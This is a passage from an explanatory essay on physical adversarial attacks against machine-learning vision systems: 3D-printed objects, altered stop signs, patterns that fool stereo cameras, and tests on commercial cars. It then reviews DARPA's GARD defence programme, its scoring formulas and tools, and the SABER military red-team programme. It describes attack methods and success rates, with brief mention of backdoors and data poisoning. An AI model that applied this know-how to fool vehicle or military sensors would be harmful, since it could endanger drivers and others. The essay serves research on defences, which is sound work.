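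At each step, the computer draws a new sample of views, calculates how changing the colouring would affect the score in each, and makes the adjustment that most improves the average score. It can calculate these effects because, in any given view, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours of points on the object's surface. Athalye later used the same averaging to break the randomised defences of 2018.

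In simulation, the team coloured ten kinds of object to make Inception v3 give wrong labels, with 20 randomly chosen labels for each. The classifier gave the intended label in 83.4% of random views on average, though the figure varied widely between objects. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in ten. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

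The turtle is a strong answer to Lu's point about angle but a weaker answer to the point about distance, because the simulated camera moved only between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object. A car approaching a junction covers a far greater range. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the classifier. They concluded that adversarial objects were "a practical concern for real world systems", but they had not tested such a system.

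Detectors took slightly longer to fool. In October 2017, Lu's group published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that Eykholt's team had shared. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled two standard detectors with both physical objects and digital images, although they needed large changes. Eykholt's team adapted its stickers to attack YOLO that same month. By the time DARPA launched GARD, such attacks had been shown to be possible, but Lu's objection was still a fair warning that they were difficult.

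### Whether a real attacker would bother

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accepted that the attacks worked but doubted that anyone would choose them. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing ones anyway.

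They mainly criticised research on defences against small changes. They found well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They could not find a real product where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. Many of the defences also caused more mistakes on ordinary images, which made it easier for an attacker to succeed by repeatedly submitting unaltered ones.

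They illustrated the problem with Mądry's MNIST defence, which nobody had broken using the kind of attack it was designed to resist. When they let an attacker change the background around a digit by any amount, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, typically after about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model.

This is a serious criticism of much of the pixel research, but it is a weaker argument against studying physical attacks. Gilmer and colleagues described the altered stop signs as "far from subtle", so they were never a good example of a small change. DARPA's best-known example therefore gives little support to the kind of defence most researchers were working on.

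Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, took a partly different view in the same paper. He argued that, for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Small-change attacks often meet those conditions. He also defended the research as basic science that might help security later.

Gilmer's team conceded that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. Both advantages probably matter more in a war than at a suburban junction, since soldiers who find a sign or marker knocked over will suspect interference. But an enemy can also use smoke, tarpaulins and decoys, and a defence that handles only carefully designed stickers would not help much against those. GARD's plan to test defences against whole scenarios partly addressed this criticism.

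### Tests on commercial cars

Five months after DARPA's press release, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers, who did not have access to the car's model, described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. If they were right, DARPA had no such attack to cite in its February press release.

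Attacks were much less successful in a broader test, reported by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a car park. They used three published attacks, built on two publicly available detectors, to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

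Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time and two worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attackers had moved their patterns between research models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, one of only two car models that had stop-sign recognition. One of them used the detector version of Eykholt's method, a later form of the 2017 sticker attack.

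Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as one second, and kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers had hidden it for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that is not there needs to succeed only once. If the chance of success at each of m moments is x, then:

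chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x at 50% and five such moments, a hiding attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding and a creating attack about 97%. This is even harder on hiding attacks than Lu's majority vote would be. The calculation probably exaggerates the gap because it treats the moments as independent, when a pattern that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang's team tried, and the car that failed had it.

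The tests took place at 5 mph in bright sunshine, and the attackers had no access to the cars' software. A government that bought the same car and studied it for months might do better. Wang's team did not try to make a car misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which was DARPA's example. They thought the outcome of such an attack would depend partly on whether a car's software replaces an earlier reading with a later one.

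Some newer work on sign attacks still uses older datasets and classifiers. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) includes attacks that make classifiers mislabel stop signs as speed limit signs, but tests sign recognition on the same LISA and German datasets. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) attacks a classifier called GTSRB-CNN with signs printed on A4 paper.

Other researchers have moved from altering signs to manipulating how the vehicle drives. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer it towards a destination the attacker has chosen. *Beyond Crash* reports high success rates, but in tests with a driving simulator and a small model car. Military interest has continued, with the US Army's ground-vehicle centre and BMW helping to fund *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based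 Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), a study of similar attacks on driving systems that combine vision and language.

The results closest to DARPA's scenario came in September 2026 from *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026). The attack targeted stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two images. It used simple repeating patterns rather than altered signs, and made one commercial camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. In a real driving test, half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. Designing the patterns required no machine learning, much as Gilmer's team would have expected. The patterns misled both conventional distance calculations and neural networks, so making the machine learning robust would not be enough to stop them.

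## What the solicitation asked for and how it would measure success

In the BAA, DARPA asked for a theory of what makes machine learning defensible, general defences based on sound principles, and a testbed to show which defence worked best in a given situation. It refused to fund work "solely focused on developing defenses to specific attacks", because an attacker who is blocked can try a different attack. Teams also had to account for any attack published during the programme's four years, so a defence tuned to the attacks of 2019 could be out of date before the final test.

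DARPA also made Siegelmann's comparison with the immune system in the BAA, pointing to biological systems in which "multiple mechanisms work synergistically". The body has barriers that keep most germs out, cells that attack anything unfamiliar, and antibodies made for a particular infection. An ML system could likewise clean its input, compare readings from several sensors and adjust its defences after an attack, so that an attacker who got past one layer would still face the others.

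Layers help only if no single input can defeat them all, though. In 2018 tests, Athalye's team found that adversarial training combined with another defence did worse than adversarial training alone. DARPA warned that copying biology faithfully was not evidence of robustness, and it promised to judge every method by how well it defended a system.

### Teams, phases and the rule on attacks

DARPA planned to fund several teams to work on theory and defences, and a single team to build the testbed. An organisation could bid for both kinds of work but could win only one, so nobody would build the test for their own defence. A government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests, including at least one in the physical world in each phase.

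| Phase | Length | What the defences had to handle | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor: still images, a single audio source or a single camera | Starting level |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of one type, such as two cameras; predictions as well as labels | Black-box access, combined attacks, backdoors |
| 3 | 18 months | Mixed sensors, such as audio with video; defences that adapt or collect more data | White-box access, more resources |

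A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually through data poisoning, and later triggers with a particular input. Combining different types of sensors should make deception harder, because an attacker has to fool a camera and a microphone in ways that agree with each other.

Every team building defences had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. The image datasets had to be at least as large as ImageNet. The first audio tasks were to classify sounds and to identify a speaker from among 20 people with the same accent and language.

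DARPA listed white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's inner workings, as an addition only in Phase 3. This is a little odd, because they had been the standard test in research on pixel attacks for years. DARPA said elsewhere that the scenarios would cover a range of attacker knowledge, so the evaluator could have used white-box attacks earlier. Otherwise, a team could have passed Phase 1 with a defence that a well-informed attacker would break.

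DARPA also limited GARD to published attacks and barred teams from developing new ones. The testbed team could adapt published attacks when a scenario required it. Athalye's team had needed attacks tailored to each defence, so GARD's tests depended heavily on how freely the testbed team adapted the published ones. The rule also left teams with no physical audio attacks to defend against because, according to DARPA, nobody had yet published one. DARPA promised to renegotiate the work if published attacks ran short.

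### The two scores

DARPA built its main scores from four measurements of accuracy:

N = accuracy with no attack and no defence

P = accuracy under attack with no defence

B = accuracy under attack with an existing "baseline" defence

M = accuracy under attack with the new defence

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

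DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

A DFOM of 1 means that the defence has undone all the damage from the attack, and a DIBD above 1 means that it has beaten the baseline. DARPA suggested the Madry defence as the baseline. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of images right normally and 10% under attack. The baseline raises accuracy under attack to 42%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 0.50. The baseline recovers 32 points, so the new defence's DIBD is 40 ÷ 32, or 1.25.

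| Input | Phase 1: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 2: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 3: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The defence in the example easily passes the Phase 1 DFOM target but narrowly misses the DIBD target. It would need an accuracy of just over 51.6% to pass both.

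The later targets have a more serious problem. The baseline has a DFOM of its own, (B − P) / (N − P), which is 0.40 in the example. Dividing the new defence's DFOM by the baseline's gives DIBD:

DIBD = DFOM of the new defence ÷ DFOM of the baseline

A defended model under attack will rarely be more accurate than the undefended model in normal use. If M cannot exceed N, the new defence's DFOM cannot exceed 1, and DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. In the example that ceiling is 2.5, so even a perfect defence would miss the final image target of 3. The final target of 100 for sound and video is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. With N at 90% and P at 10%, the baseline would have to score below 10.8%, barely better than no defence.

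The same difficulty arises with real figures for images. If an undefended network gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 images right normally and none right under attack, the 45.8% that Mądry's network scored under attack limits DIBD to about 2.1. GARD planned to use larger and harder datasets, on which the baseline would probably do worse and so allow a higher DIBD. DARPA may have set such high targets for sound and video because it expected a defence designed for images to barely work on them. In that case, a high DIBD would partly measure how poor the baseline was. For example, if the baseline raises accuracy from 10% to 11% and a new defence raises it to 20%, DIBD is 10 but DFOM is only 0.125.

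DARPA argued that DIBD was the better score for comparing a defence across scenarios, because the baseline would show how hard each scenario was. That argument is weakened by the fact that the highest possible DIBD score varies between scenarios, so a defence can be perfect in two of them and still get very different scores. DFOM is easier to interpret, and requiring both scores protects against the worst distortions.

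Neither score includes the new defence's accuracy on unaltered inputs. A defence could therefore score well while causing more mistakes in ordinary use, one of the faults that Gilmer's team had found in published defences. DARPA partly covered this with additional measures, including false alarms, computing time and energy use, but set no numerical targets for them. It also said that a defence might exceed a target and still require too many resources to be practical.

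The pass mark is also unclear. DARPA wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. Taken literally, this wording requires only the best tenth of the samples to reach the target. DARPA more likely meant that nine samples in ten should reach it, which is far more demanding.

### What DARPA excluded, and the price of openness

Most of the exclusions follow from GARD's focus on inputs that make a model behave wrongly. DARPA left out privacy attacks, which do not change a model's answers, and ordinary cybersecurity, which is not specific to machine learning. These limits are sensible for a research programme, but a real attacker can combine the methods, for example by hacking a system to steal a model and then using the model to design a white-box attack.

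DARPA accepted detection as part of a defence and gave the example of a system that stops taking input once it notices an attack. But it would not fund methods that only detect attacks, since they do "not fully address the problem". A car that recognises a tampered stop sign still has to decide whether to stop, and an attacker who can trigger the detector at will can disable the system.

The exclusion of military systems and datasets mattered most because it allowed the teams to work in public. DARPA called GARD basic research "under general adversarial assumptions" and did not want the scenarios to imitate any particular military system. Bruce Draper, a computer scientist who took over from Siegelmann shortly before the research began, said in *Episode 6* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast in 2023 that all of GARD's research was open to everyone. He argued that an enemy could paralyse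 a city by making its self-driving cars crash, without attacking a military target, so civilian systems needed the same defences.

Draper also compared the approach to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them. DARPA (2021) quoted him as saying that a technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things". The comparison is only partly right, because cryptographers can publish a method whose security depends on a secret key, and can estimate how much work it would take to break a key of a given length. No such estimate exists for ML defences, as Draper acknowledged in the podcast. There were still reasons to be open about ML defences, since the attacks were already public and it had taken outsiders to expose the weak defences of 2018.

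Openness limited how close GARD could get to military use. Siegelmann told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that when she showed DARPA colleagues one of her own examples, "they all started screaming that the room was not secure enough". In public she used the example of a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows, which an AI system took for a herd of cows. A public programme could develop general methods but could not work on the kind of case that had alarmed her colleagues, so someone else would have to find out whether the methods worked on military sensors and targets. GARD therefore could not test the military claim DARPA had made to Congress. For basic research done largely at universities, openness was probably worth this limitation.

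### The first teams and the 2021 tools

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the first teams in a four-year, multimillion-dollar project, with Intel as prime contractor. They began with object detection in images and video, looking for coherence in space, time and meaning. A real object generally moves smoothly from frame to frame and fits its surroundings, while a deceptive pattern may not.

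The University of Maryland received $3.1 million over four years, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Tom Goldstein, one of Shafahi's co-authors on the inevitability paper, led the project. His team wanted defences mathematically proven to withstand certain attacks, and planned to study civilian systems such as copyright detectors and stock-market bots. About halfway through the programme, Draper told Federal News Network that 13 teams were taking part.

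In December 2021 DARPA announced a set of free tools. Armory, the testbed, tests defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. It draws many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started before GARD and that also covers some of the privacy attacks GARD excluded. APRICOT is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. Google contributed a collection of defences it knew were broken, so that researchers could practise finding the faults.

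DARPA does not appear to have published DFOM or DIBD results against its targets. Its programme page, *GARD*, describes the aims and the tools but gives no scores. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed tools to the Pentagon's central AI office, which could adapt them for military use. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to 'Trick'*, which reported these remarks, gives no figures either. A year before the funding ended, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that theory lagged behind practice and "there's still a long way to go".

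Some baseline results published with Armory show how much the scores depend on how accuracy is measured. In one test, an attacker placed a patch in simulated driving scenes. An undefended detector found 94% of objects without the attack and 75% with it, while a defended version found 83% under attack. That gives a DFOM of 0.42, above the Phase 1 target. The attack also reduced the undefended detector's average precision, which penalises false detections as well as missed objects, from 0.90 to 0.50. The defended version scored only 0.57 under attack. On that measure, DFOM is about 0.18, well below the target. Under attack, the undefended detector reported more than 22 non-existent objects per image, and the defended one nearly 14.

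### SABER and the battlefield

In January 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* mentioned that a related programme would deal more specifically with the military, but did not name it. In March 2025, DARPA invited proposals for a programme that fits the description, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

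SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack the military's own AI-controlled ground vehicles and drones. DARPA explained that earlier researchers had mostly assumed "pristine control" of a model's inputs and full access to the model. Their results therefore gave an upper limit on the damage an attack might do, and nobody knew how close a real enemy could come to it. Most attacks failed in the 2024 tests on commercial cars, which suggests that real attacks can fall far short of that limit. DARPA states on its programme page, *SABER*, that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". GARD, which had ended about a year before SABER opened, had hardly studied those risks.

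SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination, and in the other it tries to make drones fail their missions. The red team can use printed objects, hacking and electronic warfare, which includes interference with sensors. It can also steal a model's weights by hacking, so SABER combines attacks that GARD had kept separate. It can't take over a vehicle's steering directly, because the attack has to work through the AI.

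DARPA measures success by the effectiveness of the attack:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the θ terms are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above its starting level by the end of each exercise, but the score can rise without the attack doing more damage. With equal weights of one third, P at 0.8 and T and C both at 0.5, ARTE is 1.67. Cutting T and C to about 0.24 each would raise it by 40% while the vehicle performed as well as before. A cheaper, faster attack is an advantage in war, but a reader of the final score would need to see its parts to know whether the attack also did more damage.

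SABER also gives up GARD's openness. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that it would have to approve any publication and that people attending the exercises would need at least a SECRET clearance. It also wrote that SABER "is not interested in defense", which leaves any repairs to others, although the red team would share what it learned with the teams whose systems it attacked.

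DARPA awarded contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. HigherGov, a contracts database, lists another contract worth up to $4.7 million, which drew 51 bids and runs from February 2026 to January 2028. BidPulsar, a similar service, names Lockheed Martin as the winner. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

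If the 24-month schedule began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise started around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, with the drones to follow. DARPA has not announced any results, and the secrecy rules make a detailed public account unlikely.
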